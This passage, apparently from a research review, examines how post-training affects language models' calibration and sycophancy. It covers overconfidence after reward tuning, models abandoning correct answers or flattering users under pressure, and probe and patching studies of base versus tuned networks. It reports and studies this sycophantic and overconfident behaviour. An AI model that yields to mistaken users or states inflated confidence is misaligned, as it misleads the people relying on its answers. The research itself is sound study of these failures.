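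On this account, the habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct. This could happen even if no one preferred confident wording. The experiments show that the overconfidence exists but do not isolate its cause. Xiao and colleagues also chose their four models because the models were poorly calibrated, and passed over the official 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 partly because its calibration was decent, so their results can't show how common the problem is.

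### Overconfidence without approval

Verified rewards can make a model overconfident too. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a reward for correct final answers. During training, its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 88% to over 98%. These are its results across five maths tests, with confidence read from token probabilities:

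| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE | 31.1 points | 24.8 points |
| Gap where confidence exceeded accuracy | 31.2 points | 36.2 points |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

The overall error fell because the model was right more often. Where it was already overconfident, it became more so, and its confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The tuning did not use anyone's approval, so flattering judges cannot explain the change. The calculation for a simple reward predicts it.

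Benchmarks create a similar incentive. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Human judges could do better by preferring honest doubt to a wrong answer, but only if they notice that the answer is wrong.

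Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to isolate the effect of rewarding agreement. A Qwen3-8B model earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for a noncommittal reply, with a bonus for words such as "definitely". After 750 training steps, its calibration error on 1,000 MMLU questions was 10.3 points, compared with 9.7 for the starting model and 9.9 for a copy trained on correct answers. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and 0.41), so the experiment did not show the collapse named in the title.

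The experiment was too weak to rule out an effect. The 95% confidence intervals were about five points wide, and Sahoo estimates that detecting a change this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The starting model, described in the paper as a base model, had already been instruction-tuned. In a check before training, it corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts. Post-training may therefore have already damaged the model's calibration before the experiment began. The MMLU questions also didn't include a user's opinion, so the test would miss miscalibration that appears only when someone disagrees with the model.

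### Lost information or poor reporting

If a simple correction restores calibration, the information was still in the model, but its probabilities expressed it badly. The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithms of the model's probabilities by a number T and converts the results back into probabilities that sum to one. With T = 2 and two possible answers, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%, and 60% becomes 55%. The model's highest-ranked answer never changes, so its accuracy stays the same.

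Xiao and colleagues fitted T for each of their models on a set of questions with known answers. They also tried calibration-aware fine-tuning, which trained a small adapter on 3,000 such questions. The table shows the results for the three models that had been through DPO, with errors in percentage points:

| Model | ECE after DPO | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning | Accuracy, DPO → fine-tuned |
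|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu, 8 billion parameters | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 63.3% → 65.1% |

A correction using a single number removed between two-fifths and three-fifths of the error. Measured by program length, that is about the smallest intervention possible, which suggests that much of the damage was to the reporting of confidence. The correction did not always carry over to new material. On a separate set of science questions, it reduced OLMo 2's error only from 13.3 points to 11.6.

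The adapter did better, but its result is weaker evidence that the information had survived, because training on correct answers can also teach a model something new. A heavier version of the same training raised accuracy to between 83% and 85% and left calibration errors of 9 to 10 points. Training for accuracy can evidently make calibration somewhat worse even when it does not optimize for approval.

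Sahoo used a more flexible correction, which can also change the model's first choice, and fitted it on 200 questions. It cut the error of the agreement-trained model from 10.7 points to 4.2. The copy trained on correct answers ended at 3.7, and the starting model at 6.0. These figures do not support Sahoo's view that the difference between the two trained models is a lasting trace of the sycophantic reward, because the starting model ended with a larger error than either.

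Rescaling can correct confidence that is generally too high, but it can't restore a lost distinction between right and wrong answers. If two answers both have a confidence of 99% and only one is right, they stay equal at any value of T. AUROC is therefore the better guide to what a model has lost. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, it fell by about 0.05 but stayed far above chance. Nakkiran and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, whose title states that chat models' probabilities "are miscalibrated but still predict correctness" on multiple-choice questions. Most of the information about which answers are right therefore seems to survive tuning, though a small part may be lost, and overconfidence seems to be mainly a matter of default behaviour.

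Ma and colleagues are more pessimistic about training on verified rewards. They trained a small classifier to predict whether the tuned model's answers were right, and it performed poorly, with an AUROC of 0.575 across the maths tests. They conclude that the training distorted the model's internal representation. But the classifier used only statistics about the output tokens, so its failure can't show what the network's internal states contain.

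The base model can also help correct the tuned model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a method by Luo and colleagues (2025) that uses the base model's calibrated confidence to recalibrate the tuned model, without needing any correct answers. Developers who keep their base models can therefore still make some use of the calibration that tuning damaged. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) adjusts the model and its calibration together rather than correcting the calibration afterward.

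None of these repairs helps a user who sees only the text of an answer. The most encouraging early result for that user came from Tian and colleagues (2023), who found, according to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, that the confidence a tuned model states in words can be better calibrated than its token probabilities. If so, tuning had made token probabilities a less reliable measure of the model's confidence but left a better one available.

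This does not hold consistently in newer models. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for a percentage confidence in each of four options in turn, the average error was about 39 points in the base models and 61 in the tuned models in their chat format. The tuned models' percentages for the four options should have added up to 100%, but they totalled roughly 200% or more. This test is harder than asking only about a model's top answer, because three of every four options are wrong. But Ma and colleagues asked only about the answer given, and found that after training on verified rewards, the stated confidence was off by 37.2 points, compared with 24.8 for the token probabilities.

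Stated confidence can improve if training rewards it separately. Ma and colleagues had the model write a confidence score after each solution, and rewarded the score for matching how often the model's attempts at that problem succeeded. This reward affected only the words stating the confidence, and the reward for a correct answer affected only the solution. Accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as with ordinary verified rewards, and the error in stated confidence fell to 12.8 points. On 500 competition problems, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.861, compared with 0.475 after ordinary training, which is no better than chance.

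## Agreement with mistaken users before and after tuning

Language models often abandon an answer after a single doubtful sentence from a user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) challenged the answers of five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. All five had been trained with human feedback, which became the usual explanation for sycophancy. Later tests of base models and of separate training stages suggest that human feedback is at best part of the explanation.

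### One question asked three ways

In the basic test, a model is given the same question in three ways. The neutral version might ask when people first landed on the moon. In the second, the user adds a wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is 1968, but I'm really not sure." In the third, the model answers the neutral question and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Sharma and colleagues found that a wrong guess lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2, and that GPT-4 was the hardest to sway. Assistants abandoned correct answers even when they had rated their confidence above 95%.

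Some answers change without any pressure, so raw counts of changed answers can mislead. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) compared each challenge with a neutral follow-up, in which the user only mentions looking at the question again. After the neutral follow-up alone, a partly pretrained Olmo 3 7B abandoned the verdict the researchers had written for it 46% of the time. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with wrong guesses. Just naming an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", moved models at least half as far towards B as a professor's endorsement did.

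Yao and colleagues also distinguished how much a user's remark shifts a model's log-odds from how large a lead the model's answer had beforehand. Suppose a model favors 1969 over 1968 by 4 in log-odds, and a user's guess of 1968 reduces that lead by 2. The model still answers 1969, but if its lead had been only 1, the same shift would have changed its answer. Post-training made these leads about two to twenty times as large. Tuned models therefore changed fewer answers than their base models when the question included a wrong guess, even though the guess shifted their log-odds at least as much. A low rate of changed answers can simply reflect overconfidence, which also makes a model's wrong answers harder to correct.

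Unlike the moon question, the questions in tests of opinion have no right answer. They are often political, for example, and the tests measure how often the model adopts whichever view the user has stated. In tests of praise, the model comments on the same poem or argument after the user claims to like it or dislike it. Because the text is identical, a consistent difference in the comments comes from the user's attitude.

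Yielding to a user on facts and yielding on opinions need not go together. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes (simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity) detected each kind with an AUROC above 0.9. When a probe trained on one kind was tested on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.07 in a Gemma 3 model and by 0.22 to 0.30 in a Llama 3.1 model.

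### The dispute over base models

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test of opinions in 2022. In it, a user gives a short biography and a view, then asks for the model's view. For example, Alice is a language researcher who disagrees that most recent work on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track. A model that ignored users' views would match them about half the time. Anthropic's large models matched them far more often, and the rate was similar after any number of RLHF steps, including none. Perez and colleagues suggested that this happens because pretraining text contains many conversations between like-minded people.

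The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's models and got a different pattern:

| OpenAI model | Training after pretraining | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | none | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | none | 57% |
| text-davinci-001 | supervised, including highly rated samples | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | supervised, including highly rated samples | 95% |
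| text-davinci-003 | reinforcement learning | 93% |

GPT-4's base model later scored 56.7% on the same questions. Tuning evidently made OpenAI's models agree, but reinforcement learning wasn't necessary, since text-davinci-002 learned from samples people rated highly. Approval could still be the cause, because people chose the samples. But text-davinci-001 had the same type of training and agreed only 60% of the time, so the content of the feedback may have mattered more than the method.

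One proposed explanation for the conflict is that Anthropic's "zero steps" model was not a plain base model. In an earlier recipe, Anthropic had first trained the model to behave as if its prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. But when asked about this, Ethan Perez said the 2022 paper had used no such step. Differences in prompt wording and scoring don't explain the gap either, because nostalgebraist tried Anthropic's versions of both and the results barely changed.

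Other base models behave more like Anthropic's. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that agreement with users' opinions rose by 19.8% between the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of Google's PaLM, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, raised the smallest model's agreement by 26.0%. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open base models on Perez's questions and found that they agreed with the user 71–72% of the time.

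Base training data may explain some of the disagreement. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models on short moral questions, measuring how much more often a model abandoned a verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral message. In Olmo 3 7B, this figure rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, just after instructions entered the base training data. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at the first checkpoint they measured. Apertus 8B yielded little until supervised fine-tuning, when the figure rose from 10 points to 27. Since these base models differed so much, Anthropic's and OpenAI's could easily have differed too.

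Yao and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the literature, in which deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining and giving way in conversation comes from post-training. Their base models gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's, but mostly kept a right answer when the user only asked whether they were sure. Every post-trained model gave up right answers more often than its base model. This explanation can't settle the conflict between Perez and nostalgebraist, who both put the opinion in the prompt. It also doesn't fully fit Huang and Cai's results, in which most base models gave way in conversation as well.

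### What people and reward models chose

Sharma and colleagues examined whether people's preferences could explain sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted which answer people had preferred in 71.3% of new pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. The effect of matching beliefs was therefore modest, like the margins that Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found in the same data.

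A second experiment compared agreeing answers with corrections on 266 misconceptions. For each one, the researchers sampled 4,096 answers from a model instructed to agree, and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model scored these agreeing answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored agreement because it matched the best of thousands of persuasive answers against a short denial. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

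Crowd workers without internet access also usually chose the correction that came with an explanation, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. These workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so their errors show how hard it is to spot a persuasive falsehood but are not evidence of whether people enjoy being agreed with.

The effects of optimizing against such reward models were mixed. Besides praise and agreement with a wrong guess, Sharma and colleagues measured how often a model repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem:

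| Optimization | Praise that follows the user's taste | Agreement with a wrong guess | Repeating a wrong attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with Claude 2's reward model | rose | fell | fell |
| Reinforcement learning for Claude 2 | rose | no rise reported | rose |
| Reinforcement learning for an earlier 52-billion-parameter model | rose | rose | no clear trend |

In the earlier model, from Perez's study, RLHF had little effect on agreement with users' opinions but increased tailored praise and agreement with wrong guesses. A finding about opinions therefore doesn't necessarily apply to sycophancy in general. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training was partly responsible. The rise in praise is the only consistent result, and praise is also where a reward model is least able to check an answer against a fact.

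### The preference stage on its own

Yang and colleagues ran three tests on every public checkpoint of three open models. One test counts how often a model abandons a right answer on maths or medicine under increasingly elaborate rebuttals. Another uses Perez's opinion questions. The third, ELEPHANT, covers personal advice and counts replies that validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise. The scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

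| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Facts | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Facts | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
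| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points in those four, but the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. Most of the rise in the advice scores occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning. In Olmo 3, the largest rise in the opinion scores came during training with verified rewards, which does not depend on anyone's approval.

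However, approval may have influenced these models earlier, through their supervised data, much of which came from larger preference-tuned models. Yang and colleagues could not measure that influence. Also, people did not supply the preference labels for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) got a much less reassuring result from a different test of Olmo 3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models first answered correctly, and followed each answer with one of 11 short objections, none of which named another answer. Olmo switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Tülu 3's rate fell slightly during DPO. In Yang and colleagues' test, rebuttals had already overturned about 60% of Olmo's right answers before DPO,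 so that test may have been too harsh to show a similar increase.

The cause seems to have been the models that wrote the training pairs. For about half of Olmo's preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model yielded to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller. After training on these pairs alone, the tuned model yielded 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the preferred and rejected labels were swapped. Across 15 training runs with other pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

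Yet the data contained almost no open flattery. About 6% of the preferred answers and 6% of the rejected ones agreed with the user's stance, and when only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not help. DPO can therefore make a model much more sycophantic without any human judge who likes flattery. Shapira and colleagues analysed a different route, in which agreement itself earns a higher reward.

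AI judges can also add some pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge model favour agreement. They then trained a small Llama model on scores from judges instructed to either emphasize or suppress those values. Emphasis raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points relative to suppression. With randomly chosen values, emphasis sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

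A model's average rate of yielding can also stay stable while the questions it yields on change. Huang and Cai found that, after allowing for answers that changed without pressure, a base model's behaviour under pressure predicted little about which questions the finished model would yield on. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from the checkpoint after DPO removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a model that other developers had tuned from the same base removed only 19%. Post-training may therefore determine which questions a model yields on even if it leaves the amount of yielding about the same.

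No comparable public record exists for the leading closed models, because their developers don't release checkpoints from each training stage. The open models in these experiments had 3 to 8 billion parameters, except for a few of Huang and Cai's.

### Whether the right answer survives

The simplest way to check whether a model that agrees with a mistaken user can still answer correctly is to ask again without the user's opinion. Wei and colleagues tested this with 2,500 false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest of their instruction-tuned models rejected nearly every sum when asked neutrally. The same models tended to accept the sums when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with them, so the cause was not an inability to add.

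Sharma and colleagues used only poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, and still found assistants repeating the user's wrong attribution. Blank and colleagues used only questions the models had just answered correctly, so the rise from 12% to 32% cannot come from a loss of knowledge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised inappropriate agreement without any training, by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, by placing a profile of the user directly before the question.

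Asking again in a neutral setting shows that the model can give the correct answer, but not what happens inside it while it agrees with a mistaken user. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examined twelve open models and found that many of the same attention heads (components that move information between words) respond to false statements and to users' false beliefs. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed the model's accuracy at judging facts, which went from 69% to 70%. The heads evidently reduced sycophancy and were not needed for judging facts. The same check on Qwen3-8B is less informative because its accuracy was 50% before and after, about chance for true-or-false questions.

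Probe results from reasoning models are consistent with this. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used internal activity at the end of each sentence to predict how strongly a model leaned towards the user's wrong answer over the right one. A model that leans towards the wrong answer still distinguishes it from the right one.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in chat models, probes trained to detect other kinds of falsehood were close to chance at detecting sycophantic ones. Such probes did better in the base models, though their AUROC stayed below 0.75. Post-training seems to have changed how the network represents sycophantic falsehoods, but this does not show that the model lost any facts.

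Tuning might leave a model's facts intact but weaken its judgement about when to defend them. Yao and colleagues found that when a user's reply named a wrong answer, the tuned Mistral model gave up nearly all its answers, even the firmest, which its base model almost never gave up. Llama 3.1's base model switched about half the time however firm the answer, so it had no sensitivity to firmness for tuning to remove. The tuned Qwen2.5 model still kept about three-quarters of its firmest answers. Mistral's change may be a case of reshaping, but a simple instruction might reverse it, and the researchers did not try one.

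### Training models to disagree

Wei and colleagues also tried to train models not to agree with mistaken users. They turned public language datasets into true and false claims, added a user who agreed or disagreed with each claim at random, and trained the model to answer according to whether the claim was true. They first removed every claim the model could not already judge correctly, since it could not have learned from those claims to follow the truth rather than the user's opinion. The extra training took 1,000 steps, or about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the 8-billion-parameter model.

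Afterwards the larger models rejected almost all the false sums, whatever the user thought. The training data contained no mathematics, so it can't have taught them the sums. The smallest model began to agree with every false sum, probably because it had only been guessing which claims were true. Agreement on opinions fell less, by 4.7–10.0%, and Papadatos and Freedman (2024) note in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* that the improvement did not carry over from questions about language research to politics and philosophy. These models had been instruction-tuned rather than trained with RLHF, so the experiment shows that sycophancy can be shallow but doesn't test the sycophancy that approval-based tuning produces.

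In Pandey's experiments, DPO on examples of resisting false beliefs cut sycophancy by 93% in a Mistral model and 46% in a Gemma model, and probes could still detect the internal signal for falsehood about as well as before. Meta's update from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, which kept the base model but changed the post-training, cut sycophancy tenfold and left the shared attention heads in place. Preference tuning can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, and there is little sign that either change affects the model's knowledge of the facts.

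Papadatos and Freedman corrected the reward instead. They trained a probe inside UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, to score how sycophantic an answer was, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They then used best-of-N sampling, in which a separate language model wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and the reward selected the best one. As the number of comments to choose from grew, the ordinary reward selected comments that depended more on whether the user liked the poem, while the corrected reward selected comments that depended on it less. The language model's parameters never changed, so it could already write the more even-handed comments.

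A penalty of this kind works only as well as its probe. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a probe trained on prompts containing wrong suggestions also worked on new questions and a new dataset. But with its original cut-off, the probe did no better than chance when users objected after the model had answered.

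## Comparisons inside the network

A model's answers don't always show whether tuning removed an ability or only stopped the model from using it. A base model and its tuned version usually have the same architecture, so researchers can also compare their internal workings part by part.

### Weights, activations and directions

Subtracting the base model's weights, or parameters, from the tuned model's shows how many changed and by how much. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it reads a particular text, so researchers compare them by giving both models the same text. A direction is a pattern across many activations that represents a concept. To find a direction for truth, researchers can average the activations for true and false statements separately, then subtract one average from the other.

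If a probe (a classifier trained on activations) can sort new statements into true and false, the activations contain information about truth. But the model may not use that information, and may not have had to compute it. Laubrock trained probes to detect whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The probes did well in every model, but so did classifiers that only counted words.

A causal intervention tests whether the model uses the information in its activations. Researchers change an activation while the model is running and see whether the output changes. They may add a direction to the activations, or use patching, which replaces an activation with one from a run on a different text.

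### How DPO avoided toxic text

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used these tools to study how DPO made GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model, produce less abusive text. They first trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then looked for parts of the network that pushed its activations in the probe's toxic direction.

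They found such parts in the feed-forward layers, which process each token's internal state separately. Each of the model's 24 layers contains 4,096 pairs of vectors, a key k and a value v. The layer compares the current state x with every key, and the better the match, the more of the paired value it adds to the state:

layer output = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) × vᵢ

Here σ is a function that turns a poor match into a number near zero. Each value vector makes some words more likely, and one in layer 19 mostly promotes swear words. Subtracting that vector from the final state lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

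For DPO, Lee and colleagues built about 24,600 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary one, and the rejected continuation was generated while the probe pushed GPT-2 towards toxicity. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Yet the weights had hardly changed. Each set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 would mean no change in direction). The toxic value vectors were essentially unchanged, but the model activated them less strongly. Small adjustments in earlier layers added up to an offset, a consistent shift in the model's internal state that made that state a poorer match for the toxic keys.

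The offset came mostly from pairs that were almost inactive. In GPT-2, σ gives many poor matches a slightly negative number instead of zero. DPO had shifted many value vectors slightly in the direction opposite to the offset, and multiplying them by these negative numbers reversed the shifts. Together, the small shifts in thousands of vectors moved the state away from the toxic keys without changing any one weight much.

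*MetaSteer* derives a similar picture from the mathematics of DPO. Suppose the preferred answer begins with "No" and the rejected one with "Yes". The gap between the two words' log-probabilities is

log P(No) − log P(Yes) = h · (e_No − e_Yes)

where h is the final internal state and each e is the output vector for that word. The quickest way to widen the gap is to move h along the fixed direction e_No − e_Yes. *MetaSteer* (2026) therefore approximates DPO as adding a fixed vector to the state, though the formula is exact only at the token where the two answers first differ.

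The GPT-2 experiment is a clear case of steering, because the model kept the components that produce toxic text and used them less. But the DPO task was unusually narrow. The same probe helped locate the toxic components and generate the rejected text, whereas human approval depends on tone, length, accuracy and much else. Lee and colleagues also studied the suppression of an existing behaviour, which provides little evidence about whether approval can build a new skill, such as defending a wrong answer well.

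### Knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared larger models on four points. They mainly compared the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, Meta's Instruct version and a supervised version from the Tülu 3 project. They repeated much of the work on Mistral models.

To find where a model stores facts, researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the model's output shifted towards "true". The activations that mattered were at the subject, the object and the last token. Maps of these effects were almost identical for the base and Instruct models, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on every set of statements.

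Activations patched from the base model into the tuned model nearly always worked, but those patched from the tuned model into the base model often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and develops some new ones.

The base model's direction for truth still worked well after post-training. A probe trained on the base model classified the Instruct model's activations about as accurately as the Instruct model's own probe, with differences of less than four percentage points on six sets of statements. Adding the base model's truth direction also changed the tuned models' answers as effectively as adding their own. Post-training changed the direction for refusing harmful requests much more. The base model's refusal direction had little in common with the tuned models' directions and generally had little effect in them.

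To study confidence, Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which make all of a model's predictions more or less certain without changing their order, much as temperature scaling does. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so the researchers conclude that entropy neurons can't explain why tuned models are more confident. This doesn't quite follow, because they compared the neurons' weights rather than their activity. In GPT-2, the toxic vectors' activity fell even though their weights stayed the same. Entropy neurons could be involved in the same way, so comparing their activity would be a better test.

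These results are good evidence that post-training leaves simple factual knowledge in place. They don't isolate the effect of approval-based fine-tuning, because Meta did not build its Instruct model from the Tülu 3 supervised version. The statements were also short and plainly true or false, and the work on sycophancy showed that a probe for plain falsehoods can miss those a model endorses because a user seems to favor them.

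### Information that a model has but does not use

A model can represent a fact and still answer as if it did not. Laubrock tested six base models and their tuned versions on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models gave poor answers, which post-training corrected. On questions about who wrote a text, post-training made the answers worse, although the probes still did well.

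Patching helped to locate the change. From the middle layers onwards, copying activations from one checkpoint to the other transferred the change at the positions after the text, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer, but not at the positions of the text itself. In earlier layers, the representation of the text sometimes contributed too. Post-training had therefore mostly changed how the model used the text to produce an answer.

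A small amount of data was enough to make such a change. Laubrock fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles written by people and by AI. The labelled articles improved the model's judgements of whether AI wrote newspaper and textbook passages, but reversed its judgements on chat messages, where different features mark AI writing. The probes on the text itself changed little.

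This makes the evidence on stored knowledge less reassuring. If approval teaches a model to give answers that don't reflect what it represents internally, its users get wrong answers even though the knowledge is intact. This is still steering if a suitable prompt or a little training restores the right answers. A probe alone can't show that this is possible, because the probe itself helps extract the information.

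### The preference stage by itself

Several 2026 studies separate preference tuning from the stages around it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 7B could recall information from its prompt, and whether a probe could find that information in its activations:

| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Recall failures out of 400 | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
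| Base | 194 | 78.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 58 | 95.3% |
| After DPO | 49 | about the same |
| After verified rewards | 48 | about the same |

Nearly all of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, as in Laubrock's work on authorship. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found no sign that the preference stage destroys information about truth. In Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, probes for truth made fewer errors on the supervised, DPO and final versions than on the base model, regardless of how many labelled examples the probes were trained on.

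Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, ran a more controlled comparison. They used either supervised fine-tuning or DPO to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B to be more or less sycophantic, or more or less prone to repeating text. For each behaviour, they selected the few dozen units in the feed-forward layers that best predicted it, then found the main directions in which those units' activity varied. The average overlap with the base model's directions was 0.94 after DPO and 0.75 after supervised fine-tuning, where 1 would mean no change. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the internal structure behind a behaviour, while reward-based training mostly changes how the model uses it.

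That conclusion fits the GPT-2 experiment, but DPO may just have changed the model's behaviour less. On one measure of sycophancy, the supervised copies scored 0.89 when trained to flatter and 0.44 when trained not to, while the two DPO copies scored 0.37 and 0.34. Training that barely changes a behaviour would likely preserve the structure behind it. A fair test would compare the two methods after they had changed behaviour by the same amount.

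### Counting the weights that change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints and found that reinforcement learning and preference tuning had changed only about 5–30% of the weights. DPO changed 19% of the weights in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and 5% in the 70-billion-parameter one, while supervised fine-tuning typically changed 85–94%. When they repeated a DPO run but let it change only the weights that had changed the first time, the second model was nearly identical to the first and scored slightly better.

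The dispute is over what counts as unchanged. These models store weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring values is wider for large weights than for small ones. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. A weight of 0.0005 could therefore change by 1.5% and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called a fixed tolerance unreliable and used one that scales with the size of the weight. They found that 36–92% of the weights were unchanged in models trained on verified rewards, compared with 0.6–19% after supervised fine-tuning. They did not recount the DPO models.

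Rounding also hides changes. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient (the signal to change) at each step of training on verified rewards. But an update must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to alter its stored value. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. A typical step is about 0.000003, so it could take some 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which storing the weights more precisely removed most of the sparsity but did not improve performance.

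Some of the pattern is real, because reinforcement learning changes fewer stored weights than supervised fine-tuning does under either count. Zhu and colleagues also found that training runs with different data and algorithms tended to change the same weights. In one part of the network, the overlap was about 58%, compared with the 43% expected by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write. DPO on unfamiliar text changed more than 90% of the weights, while supervised training on a model's own selected answers changed about 10%, so approval does not seem to be what limits the changes. Removing the KL penalty from a reinforcement learning run made almost no difference to the share of weights changed. This casts some doubt on Lee and colleagues' suggestion that the penalty explains why DPO's changes to GPT-2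 were so small and widespread, although the size of changes and their number are different measures.

A low percentage of changed weights is weak evidence of a small change in what the model can do, because the effect depends on what those weights do, which a count does not measure. In the larger Tülu 3 model, DPO changed 5% of the weights, which is more than 3 billion numbers, or nearly 7 gigabytes. That is far larger than the short programs that drew strong performance from base models. In GPT-2, tiny weight changes more than halved the toxicity score.

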